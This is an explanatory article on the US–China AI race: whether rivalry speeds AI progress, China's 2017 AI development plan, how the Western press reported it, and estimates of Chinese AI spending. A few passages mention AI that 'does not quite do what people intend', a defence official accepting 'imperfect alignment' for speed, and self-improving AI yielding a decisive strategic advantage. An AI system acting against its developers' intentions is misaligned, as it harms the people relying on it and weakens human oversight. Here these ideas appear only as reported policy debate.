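# The AI Race between the United States and China and Its Effect on the Pace of Progress

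## What is an AI arms race, and how would it affect the pace of progress?

An AI arms race is a contest in which two or more states build up artificial intelligence because their rivals do, with no agreed end point. Writers borrow the term from the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War, and they mostly apply it to the United States and China. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. The term now also covers competition over chatbots, chips and power stations.

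The idea of a race also shapes policy. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", with global dominance as its goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of American politicians and lobbyists citing China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. They all assume that rivalry makes speed necessary. Whether rivalry actually speeds up progress is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than either side of the argument tends to admit.

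### The countries and companies

In the United States, private laboratories build the models, while the federal government sets export rules and buys military systems. The main laboratories are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete to produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips the industry uses.

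China's cabinet, the State Council, made AI a national priority in a July 2017 plan, and companies do much of the development there too. DeepSeek is a small laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models alongside its cloud business. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, is relevant here mainly for its Ascend chips, which Chinese firms can buy when American rules bar them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Those rules, known as the chip controls, date from October 2022 and limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They target compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run models. Several of the Chinese firms release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt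 them.

These companies also compete with others in their own country. OpenAI would want to beat Google even if China had no AI industry, and DeepSeek would want to beat Alibaba. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, attributes innovation in the field to profit. That makes it hard to credit any particular advance to rivalry between states.

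### What makes a competition a race

In an innovation race, most of the reward, perhaps all of it, goes to whoever reaches a clear finish line first. The economists Grossman and Shapiro identified this as the defining feature of a race in 1985. In an ordinary market, by contrast, the firm that arrives second earns only somewhat less than the first. Patents are the standard example of a race, since two laboratories may find the same drug a week apart but only one will own it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe the payoffs as discontinuous in the time of discovery, meaning that even a slight delay can sharply reduce the reward. This gives everyone in the race a reason to hurry.

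People who think AI has a cliff usually place it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or at superintelligence, an AI far beyond people in nearly every intellectual field. If such a system could help build its own successor, a lead of a few months might compound until its holder could dominate all rivals, a position called a decisive strategic advantage.

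The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last. They argue that knowledge in AI spreads through published papers, open-weight releases and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would make a lead permanent, because technologies usually show diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity would hold the leader back while the follower caught up. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the finest chips. But those leads rest on factories and unwritten skills, and Arbel and Tokson think AI models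 are different. Nobody can yet settle whether they are right. The answer may not matter much for the pace of progress, since a government that expects a lead to become permanent will hurry either way.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre uses a strict definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Military spending in two or more nations must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the cause must be competition between them rather than domestic forces, but there need not be a prize at the end. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, comparable capabilities and closely entangled defence policies, but Scharre finds that AI does not meet the spending condition. Bloomberg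 Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

Wallace's test concerns growth, though, and a budget line can be 1 percent of the total and still double every year. Scharre's figures do show that military AI was not consuming national wealth as battleships once did, but that finding is narrower than the claim in his title.

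He thinks that "security dilemma" is the better term. Robert Jervis gave it its standard definition in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978): the steps by which a state tries to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. One of his footnotes has a neat example. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan:

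- If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage, at considerable cost.
- If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off.
- If both built, the two railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to stand where it started.

Nicholson concluded that Britain should build the railway, but Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Much of today's argument about building data centres for AI omits the same possibility.

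In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser credits Jervis with explaining how states whose goals are basically compatible can still end up in competition and at war. Jervis thought this security dilemma was milder where defence has the advantage and where defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software for its owner to repair can also find flaws in an enemy's. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can itself create the dilemma, since each country's spending then looks to the other like proof of hostile intent. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

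Stefka Schmid and three co-authors have proposed a category in between, the "geopolitical innovation race". *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary of their 2025 article by the research group PEASEC, describes governments that treat innovation as a contribution to national security and mix economic and security interests with a wish for status. States in such a race have openings to cooperate but rarely take them. Schmid and Mahlberg's *AI for border control* distinguishes this kind of race from the two older kinds by its payoffs, its networks of actors, their motives, and how society constructs the technology. This category probably fits the American and Chinese case best, but it is also the loosest and is less useful for predicting whether the contestants will speed up.

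### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" runs together at least three contests, and a country can lead in one while it trails in another.

The 2015 letter was about a contest in military AI, where what counts is what armed forces deploy. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has ordered the military to build AI into various systems, arguing that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

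The most publicized contest is over frontier models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but according to Arbel and Tokson, the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their efforts toward it. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

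The contest over diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is less about being first. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, classes AI, like electricity and telecommunications, as a general-purpose technology, one with so many applications that it can drive growth across an economy. Scharre illustrates the stakes with a historical comparison. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew 7 percent in Russia. China has gained ground in diffusion but not at the frontier. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might choose a free Chinese model over a slightly better American one because it can run the Chinese model cheaply on its own machines.

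It is unclear whether either government has decided what kind of race it is in. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes factions in both countries with different ideas of what winning would mean. A government that expects AI to decide wars will want to restrict access to its best models. One that wants market share will sell them as widely as it can, and one that wants allies will trade access for loyalty. These policies conflict, so "racing harder" can mean exporting more chips or fewer.

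### What pace means

The pace of progress is the amount by which AI improves in a given time. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use stand-ins.

Some measures of AI progress track inputs, such as money, compute and the number of researchers, while others track outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which helps because any single test soon becomes too easy for new models. Another output measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The pace of progress is the number of months that length takes to double. For diffusion, the obvious measure is the share of businesses that use AI.

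Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results and Tom's Hardware reported. That growth rate far exceeds any in Wallace's definition of an arms race. But this is commercial investment, not military spending, and the companies are competing with each other as well as with China.

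A 77 percent increase in spending does not mean that progress will be 77 percent faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories and assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, 77 percent more research compute would make progress about a third faster. Gan does not estimate the ratio, and much of the new equipment will serve customers instead of research, so the calculation only illustrates how much more spending can grow than the pace of progress.

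CEPA warns that there are so many measures available that a careful selection can support almost any story about who is ahead. The pace of progress also depends on whose progress is being measured. By matching o1, DeepSeek's R1 shortened China's capability lag, the time its best models take to match what the best American models could already do. That did not in itself advance the frontier. Rivalry could speed up the follower a great deal without making the world's best models improve any faster.

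### Faster than what?

Rivalry can accelerate progress by drawing in money, making people work faster, or showing each side what the other has proved possible. It can also slow progress by encouraging secrecy. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If Google had kept the design secret for fear of foreign rivals, everyone else would have had to discover it themselves. Trade barriers also slow progress when they keep researchers from getting the equipment they need.

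Distortion is a change in the direction of progress rather than its speed. Arbel and Tokson note that Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough chips put more effort into making models run on fewer. An American laboratory with plenty of chips has less reason to do this. Distortion can also accompany acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race to superintelligence would shorten the time available for alignment research and draw resources away from safety work.

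Any claim that an arms race speeds up progress has to compare the pace with what it would have been without the race. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is good evidence that knowledge spreads quickly, but not that hostility between the United States and China made it spread faster. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, and DeepSeek could have learned just as much from o1 if the two countries had been on excellent terms.

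How much time racing saves depends heavily on what it is compared with, as Gan's model illustrates. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing laboratories that each devote half their compute to capability research get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule set to serve their joint interest, given the risk of catastrophe, they take 69 months. If they instead halved their research share, they would take only 22.1 months, because their stock of chips keeps growing. Working backwards through Gan's formula gives a research share of less than 0.1% for the 69-month case, which is close to a halt. Racing therefore saves about four months compared with halving the research share, and more than four years compared with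 nearly halting research.

Gan's contestants are also companies. Isolating the effect of the rivalry between the United States and China would require a comparison with a world in which the two governments do not treat each other as rivals but OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba still compete as before. Nobody can observe that world, so the closest thing to evidence is a decision that commercial motives would not explain, such as an export ban that reduces sales for a country's own firms, or a subsidy for a factory that no investor would fund. Statements of motive are weaker evidence, because a company that never wanted regulation has good reason to cite China when lobbying against it.

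## What did China plan in 2017, and how was it reported abroad?

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans who believe that China is racing them often start with this document, and so do their critics. One critical account, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, begins its history of American fears with the plan. The plan is long and repetitive, and it is more open about China's weaknesses than its reputation suggests.

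### Earlier plans in both countries

In May 2016 four Chinese agencies issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. They wrote it to carry out the State Council's 2015 guidelines on "Internet+", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. They wanted Chinese AI to match the rest of the world by 2018, with a few world-leading companies and a market of about 100 billion yuan. Most of the projects were commercial products, such as smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, security systems and robots.

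That market target may have caused an early misunderstanding. In 2017 MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported that the Chinese government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. The 2016 plan has no such pledge, but its market target of 100 billion yuan was worth about $15 billion. If the magazine's figure came from this plan, a sales forecast was misreported as a pledge of public money.

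Jeffrey Ding's Oxford University report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), lists several more forerunners of the 2017 plan. A plan for "strategic emerging industries" put AI sixth among 69 tasks for the central government. In February 2017 officials added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a list of science and technology megaprojects, which receive substantial funding. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed the project, and *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already set out its main themes: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media systems, hybrids of human and machine, and autonomous systems. The State Council included all five in its 2017 national plan, though the English translation uses "swarm" instead of "crowd".

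The drafters also seem to have read American documents. In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI, and searches for the subject on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped. Ding cites analysts who found similarities between the three reports and the Chinese plan. He also writes that China's armed forces put more money into AI in response to the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, a programme to preserve America's military lead through new technology. But he warns about "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that other people read events as you would.

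The Americans were watching too. According to New America's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017), an extract from a Wired article, a White House report of October 2016 noted that China had overtaken the United States in deep-learning papers in about 2013. (Deep learning is the technique behind most modern AI.)

### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, a board game invented in China. AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world, in May 2017. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's match, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

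Many writers have called these defeats China's "Sputnik moment". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the shocked Americans founded NASA and spent heavily on science. If the comparison holds, AlphaGo is a rare clear case of one country's success making another hurry.

Much of the evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz reported in July 2017 that they had told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. Axios, Ding and an August 2017 press article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, all cite the same two professors. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used the phrase in his 2018 book, and a later paper from Harvard's Belfer Center draws on Lee. The professors were well placed to know, but repetition has made their remark look like several independent findings.

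Writers also disagree about which match shocked China. A review of Lee's book in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018) dates the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, when Ke lost, but that is too late. The New York Times article *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 2017), excerpted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, reported that same day that China was already preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI initiative, according to two professors who had consulted on it. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July, six weeks after the match, which was hardly enough time to start and finish a document of that length involving so many ministries.

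The match against Lee Sedol is a more likely influence. It set off the year's largest spike in Baidu searches for AI, and in April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what the game implied for command decisions. But AI was not on the original list of 15 megaprojects that officials announced in July 2016, four months after the match. They added it seven months later, after the White House reports had begun to appear. This timing is at least as consistent with American influence as with AlphaGo's.

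AlphaGo probably helped Chinese scientists argue for the AI support they already wanted. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because a company built it without the American government's involvement. The Third Offset is a better example of one government reacting to another, though few people outside defence circles have heard of it.

### Stages and targets

Four specialists on Chinese technology policy translated the full text into English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council set goals and an output target for each of three dates. The dollar figures below are Ding's conversions.

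| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

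These are targets for gross output, not budgets. Gross output counts sales to other firms as well as to final customers. Some English-language reports called the figures targets for market size, which Ding considers a mistranslation.

The first target, for 2020, required the fastest growth. Ding uses a market-research estimate that China's core AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling every year. After 2020 the targets imply growth of only about 20 percent a year. But the starting figure is uncertain, and the boundary between "core" and "related" industries is loose, which would give officials trying to meet the target some freedom in choosing what to count. Ding borrows a definition from the 2016 plan that treats basic research, chips and general-purpose software as core, and smart cars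 and robots as related.

The State Council gave both competitive and domestic reasons for the plan. It called AI a "new focus of international competition" and wrote that developed countries were treating it as a way to strengthen themselves and protect their security. It argued that China should therefore build a "first-mover advantage". These passages fit the idea of an AI race. The State Council also cited slowing growth, an ageing population and pollution, and described what AI might do for hospitals, courts and pensions. Much of the document is about such applications, including smart fisheries and robots for polar exploration.

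The plan called for markets to play the dominant part. Companies would choose the technology and set product standards, while the government would plan, regulate and help with funding. The plan also endorsed open-source sharing and foreign cooperation, and invited foreign firms to open research centres in China. This does not fit well with the idea of a sealed national project, though the plan also invoked the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

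### What the drafters admitted

The plan ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and said it led in speech and image recognition. But it conceded that China lacked "major original results" in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also said that China's research institutions and companies did not yet have much international influence, and that the country had far fewer leading specialists than it needed.

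Ding's figures support this. In 2015 China had 4 percent of the world market in semiconductor production, and the United States had 50 percent. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in graphics processors, then the best chips for training AI, but none of China's ten largest did. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, counted about 39,000 AI specialists in China and 78,700 in the United States, where they were more experienced.

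The State Council proposed to fix the shortage of talent by opening AI institutes, expanding graduate places and recruiting scientists from abroad. Its research plans covered many subjects, including quantum computing and systems modelled on the brain. Natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, was the last of eight "key general technologies". Readers in 2017 could not have known from the list which items would matter most, and the drafters do not seem to have known either.

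### Armed forces, surveillance and safety

The plan devotes one paragraph to the policy that foreigners usually call military-civil fusion, the fourth of its six main tasks. Universities, companies and military industry were to share research, and AI would support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. Technology was to flow both ways between the military and civilian sectors. The plan also mentions national defence briefly elsewhere. It lists no weapons programmes or military budgets, but a public document would be unlikely to include them.

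The surveillance passages are more specific. The drafters wanted AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and they expected it to be irreplaceable in keeping society stable. They also listed video analysis, biometric identification and early-warning systems for the police.

The same officials wrote more about safety and ethics than foreign press coverage suggested. Alongside the output targets, they set deadlines for regulation: ethical norms in some areas by 2020, initial laws and a capacity to assess and control AI's risks by 2025, and fuller laws by 2030. Designers would be accountable for their systems, and officials would monitor AI's effects on employment first and on social ethics in the longer run. China would also work with other countries on shared problems, including "robot alienation", a phrase the text does not explain.

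It is hard to know how seriously to take these promises. Ding points out that the government gave few specifics, and that only one of the more than 150 people at a well-known 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution. Still, the drafters cared about more than speed. They meant the state to keep AI under control, which could mean slowing some uses.

### The press coverage

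American newspapers were describing an AI arms race before China released its plan. In February 2017, John Markoff and Matthew Rosenberg argued in The New York Times' *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* that the United States had lost its "strategic monopoly" on a technology central to future warfare. Electronic Design's *China looks to compete with U.S. on artificial intelligence* repeats their anecdote about Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who expected to find the smartest people in AI inside his own department and learned that they worked at Facebook and Google. Markoff and Rosenberg added that more and more of them were in China.

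In May, Mozur and Markoff wrote that Beijing was backing AI with "vast sums of money" and that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. ImpactAlpha's *Will robots' first language be Chinese?* quotes their best-known line, which describes China's ambitions as "Philip K. Dick meets George Orwell". They mentioned plans to use AI to predict crimes, lend money, track people on camera, ease traffic jams, guide missiles and censor the internet. The official plan, which came out after their article, supports most of this list. It has sections on finance, transport, public security and monitoring the public mood. It does not mention missiles or internet censorship, although China may well have wanted AI for both.

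The plan's funding is harder to judge. Joe Mcdonald (2017), in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote that the State Council had given "no details of financial commitments". He also cited a precedent from 2009, when Beijing set a target of 5 million electric cars a year by 2020. Annual sales had reached just over 300,000 by 2016, but China had still become the largest market for electric cars, so a Chinese industrial plan can miss its targets by a wide margin and still change an industry.

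Axios announced the plan under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." and said that China meant to catch up with American AI research by 2020. The plan does not declare a war or name the United States. It compares China with "developed countries" and "globally advanced levels". In practice this must have meant the United States above all, so Axios was right about the comparison. A 2017 book by Tencent and a government research institute, which Ding translates in part, calls the United States the undoubted forerunner in AI research.

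Translations of the plan's central goal differ. In DigiChina's version, China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Axios has "premier" in place of "primary", and the Associated Press translated the goal as "a principal world center". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase allows for other centres, and China could become one without everyone else losing. The same sentence in the plan aims at a world-leading level of theory and technology, so the goal was ambitious under any of these translations.

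The reports by the Associated Press and Quartz leave out the plan's admissions of weakness and its sections on ethics. These omissions probably mattered more than any mistranslation, because the omitted passages made China look less like a single-minded rival.

People with something to gain from an American response went further. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in The Atlantic. It put the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. At a CNAS event in late 2017, Work, by then out of office, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, both urged Washington to answer China's plan with a strategy of its own. Nothing in China's plan contradicts that advice, since a country can reasonably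 want an AI strategy whatever China does. The comparison with the space race fits less well, because the plan also covers products and services such as smart watches and care homes.

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Journalists have often quoted the remark alongside the Chinese plan, but Putin was speaking for Russia, and his words are not evidence of what the State Council intended.

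### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

The strongest claim made in 2017 about China's plans became public only years later. According to Transformer, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the New Yorker article and discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

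The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had one goal and a secret budget, and the army ran it. The 2017 plan has dozens of goals and no budget, and it gives a joint role to institutions that wanted different things from it, including ministries, universities and private companies. AGI is not one of its goals. The 2017 plan comes closest in one of its many research topics, on hybrids of human and machine intelligence whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". China could have had a secret project that no public plan would reveal, so the text alone does not disprove Altman's claim. But he was using the claim to ask for money, and the official's verdict suggests that he did not support it with evidence.

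### How the translators read it

The plan's four translators published their own analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on 1 August 2017. They disagreed among themselves in ways that the headlines did not reflect.

Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, called the plan "not a moonshot". The Apollo programme had one simple objective, to put a man on the Moon and bring him back, while the Chinese plan had several. He compared the plan to a child's letter to Santa because it said little about how to achieve its aims apart from spending money. He thought the drafters had included some passages only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. China's earlier drive to bring computers into government had also pursued several aims at once, with mixed results.

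Creemers still took the plan seriously, because officials had invested real political capital in it and would put considerable resources behind it. But he rejected the idea that it was a "ploy for world domination", because he thought China's leaders were mostly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare.

Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster, of Yale, saw the plan as the work of a Ministry of Science and Technology that was losing influence. They said the ministry had attached AI to nearly every programme it ran and had secured the office that would carry out the plan. Ding later found signs of the same struggle among Chinese agencies. The 2016 plan had given four agencies responsibility for AI, and the 2017 plan put the new office under just one of them. By the time the office opened, 15 agencies had a part in it.

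Triolo and Webster also doubted that the government would lead. Private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers, so China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030 with or without a plan. They thought "leadership" was hard to define, since a company with the world's best software for Chinese speech might not be able to sell it for other languages. But they credited the plan's drafters with unusual foresight about the need for regulation.

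Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously than Creemers, who saw a wish list. She saw a detailed agenda with "sustained focus and significant funding", and she thought China might surpass the United States. In her view, the government had identified its gaps and had a method for closing each of them, including buying foreign companies. She also expected the armed forces to use civilian advances in what they call "intelligentized" warfare, though she warned that moving technology from civilian to military use would not be simple. In a later study for CNAS, which Ding summarises, she argued that Chinese military writers regarded AI as a possible "trump card", but that their thinking had not settled.

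On the text alone, Creemers has the better case about the plan's form and Kania about its intent. The plan is sprawling and includes no budget, and China plainly wanted to lead. Kania's phrase about significant funding was more a prediction than a description, but it was reasonable because the megaproject of February 2017 already had funding. None of the four described a state rushing toward one invention.

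### Two views from 2018

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, told a wide readership that China would succeed. Lee, a former senior executive at Apple and Microsoft, ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing. He argued that deep learning was moving from an age of great discoveries to one of application, in which China's many competent engineers would matter more than a few geniuses. He added that China had more data, fiercer start-ups and a helpful government. In an extract published by Asia Society, he writes that people in his Beijing neighbourhood found AlphaGo's victories "both a challenge and an inspiration".

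Some evidence supported Lee's optimism. Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) reported that in January 2018 a Tencent program called Fine Art beat Ke Jie even though Ke had a head start of two stones. The same article quotes an engineer who pointed out that much AI research was public, so Chinese researchers could follow it like everyone else. But Lee had a financial interest in Chinese start-ups. Ding co-wrote a review in Foreign Affairs objecting that Lee exaggerated the benefits of state investment, much of which had underperformed.

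In his own report, published in March 2018, Ding tried to measure the gap between the United States and China. He divided AI capability into four "drivers" and estimated each country's share of the world total for each, using whatever figures he could find for both.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; finance for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
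| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; papers at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI firms; two measures of investment | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China had about half the American score. Ding called the index a first attempt and warned against relying on the exact numbers. The weakest part is data, for which he counted phone users because he could not find comparable figures for data itself. Data is also the only driver on which China leads. Without it, China would score about 16 and the United States about 42.

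He then used the index to test the popular argument that data matters so much that China will win anyway. Few people who called data the new oil had estimated how much more it would need to matter. For the two countries to score equally, data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers (a little over five times, on his figures).

According to Ding's figures, Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11.3 percent a year earlier, while American ones received 38 percent. By another count in the same table, American AI companies raised $17.2 billion from 2012 to 2016 and Chinese ones $2.6 billion. Anyone who quoted only the 48 percent figure could report that China had taken the lead.

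## Did state priority speed up or distort AI development in China?

The evidence suggests that state priority both sped up and distorted AI development to some extent. After 2017, Chinese officials bought a lot of facial recognition technology, and their suppliers went on to release more software, including software for shops and offices. The 2017 plan contributed much less to the language models that made China a serious rival after 2022. DeepSeek, the laboratory that did most to change foreign opinion of those models, came out of a hedge fund.

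### How the plan became activity

The State Council had set goals without a budget, so ministries, cities and companies had to find the money and decide what to build. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) covers the first few months. Three military organisations had seats in the Ministry of Science and Technology's new coordinating office. In November 2017 the ministry added an advisory committee under Pan Yunhe, the author of the "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" paper. Most of its 27 members were senior academics, including an immunologist and a farming specialist, and five members came from internet and AI companies.

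Ministries then wrote their own action plans with shorter deadlines. The industry ministry's plan of December 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is far more specific than the State Council's. Its targets for 2020 included these:

- Facial recognition should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex, moving scenes.
- Chinese speech recognition should reach an average accuracy of 96 percent.
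- Translation between Chinese and English should be more than 85 percent accurate.
- Chips for data centres should perform 128 trillion calculations a second, and more than one trillion for each watt of power.
- Smart televisions should have more than 90 percent of the television market.

An engineer could test whether most of these targets had been met, unlike the goal of being "world-leading", though 85 percent means little for translation without an agreed way to score it. Judging by the list, officials in 2017 expected AI to be used in cameras, cars, drones and household gadgets, and they included conversation mainly as a feature of voice assistants.

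Cities and provinces followed with plans that resembled the national ones and promoted local industries. Shanghai signed an agreement with 15 AI organisations to start a cluster, and a high-tech zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year (about $30 million) for recruitment and innovation. By early 2018 at least six provinces had published AI policies. Beijing announced an AI park in its Mentougou district with a reported budget of $2.1 billion. However, New America's analysts saw no sign of major resources behind it and expected companies to prefer districts where other AI companies were already based.

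The science ministry also picked a "national team" of companies and gave each a field: Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. The team later grew to fifteen companies. MacroPolo's *The Plan* describes this as a way to pool resources and speed up commercial use. But all four companies were already working in their fields, and the New America analysts thought officials were keen to take credit for that work.

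Universities moved more slowly. In 2019 the education ministry approved undergraduate degrees in AI at 35 universities, and several hundred now offer them. Government investment funds also bought stakes in AI companies, and police forces and city governments bought the companies' products. These two channels probably carried more money than teaching or research grants did.

In 2018, it was reasonable to expect little from making AI a state priority. Earlier national drives for the "internet of things" (2008) and "big data" (2013) had faded, and New America's analysts concluded that the government was following a trend that private companies had started.

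### Announced money and measured money

In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, put China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or say that she meant government research. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's AI research budget of about $4 billion, which made China look unbeatable.

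In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. They started from the finance ministry's total for civilian research and development that year, 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion). Based on grants from China's main science foundation, they put AI's share of basic research at 1 to 3 percent. For applied work, they went through 594 project descriptions in government funding calls and found that 22 concerned AI by a strict standard and 85 by a loose one that included robotics and "smart" systems. They settled on a share of 3 to 10 percent. Military research is secret, so they took the part of the science budget that the ministry had left unexplained and supposed that all of it might be military. They counted about 60 percent of that as research and assumed that 1 to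 10 percent of the research concerned AI.

CSET estimated, with "very low certainty", that the Chinese government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research. The American government planned to spend a similar amount in fiscal 2020, roughly $5 billion including the Pentagon. CSET's estimate may be too high for civilian spending. STPI, an American institute that advises the White House on science policy, found $138 million of AI-focused spending in parts of three Chinese programmes, where CSET's method would give $211 million to $452 million. It concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the government's wider civilian spending on AI research. For military spending, CSET's estimate may be too low. A later CSET study of more than 18,300 military contracts suggested that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as America's, or more, according to the South China Morning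 Post.

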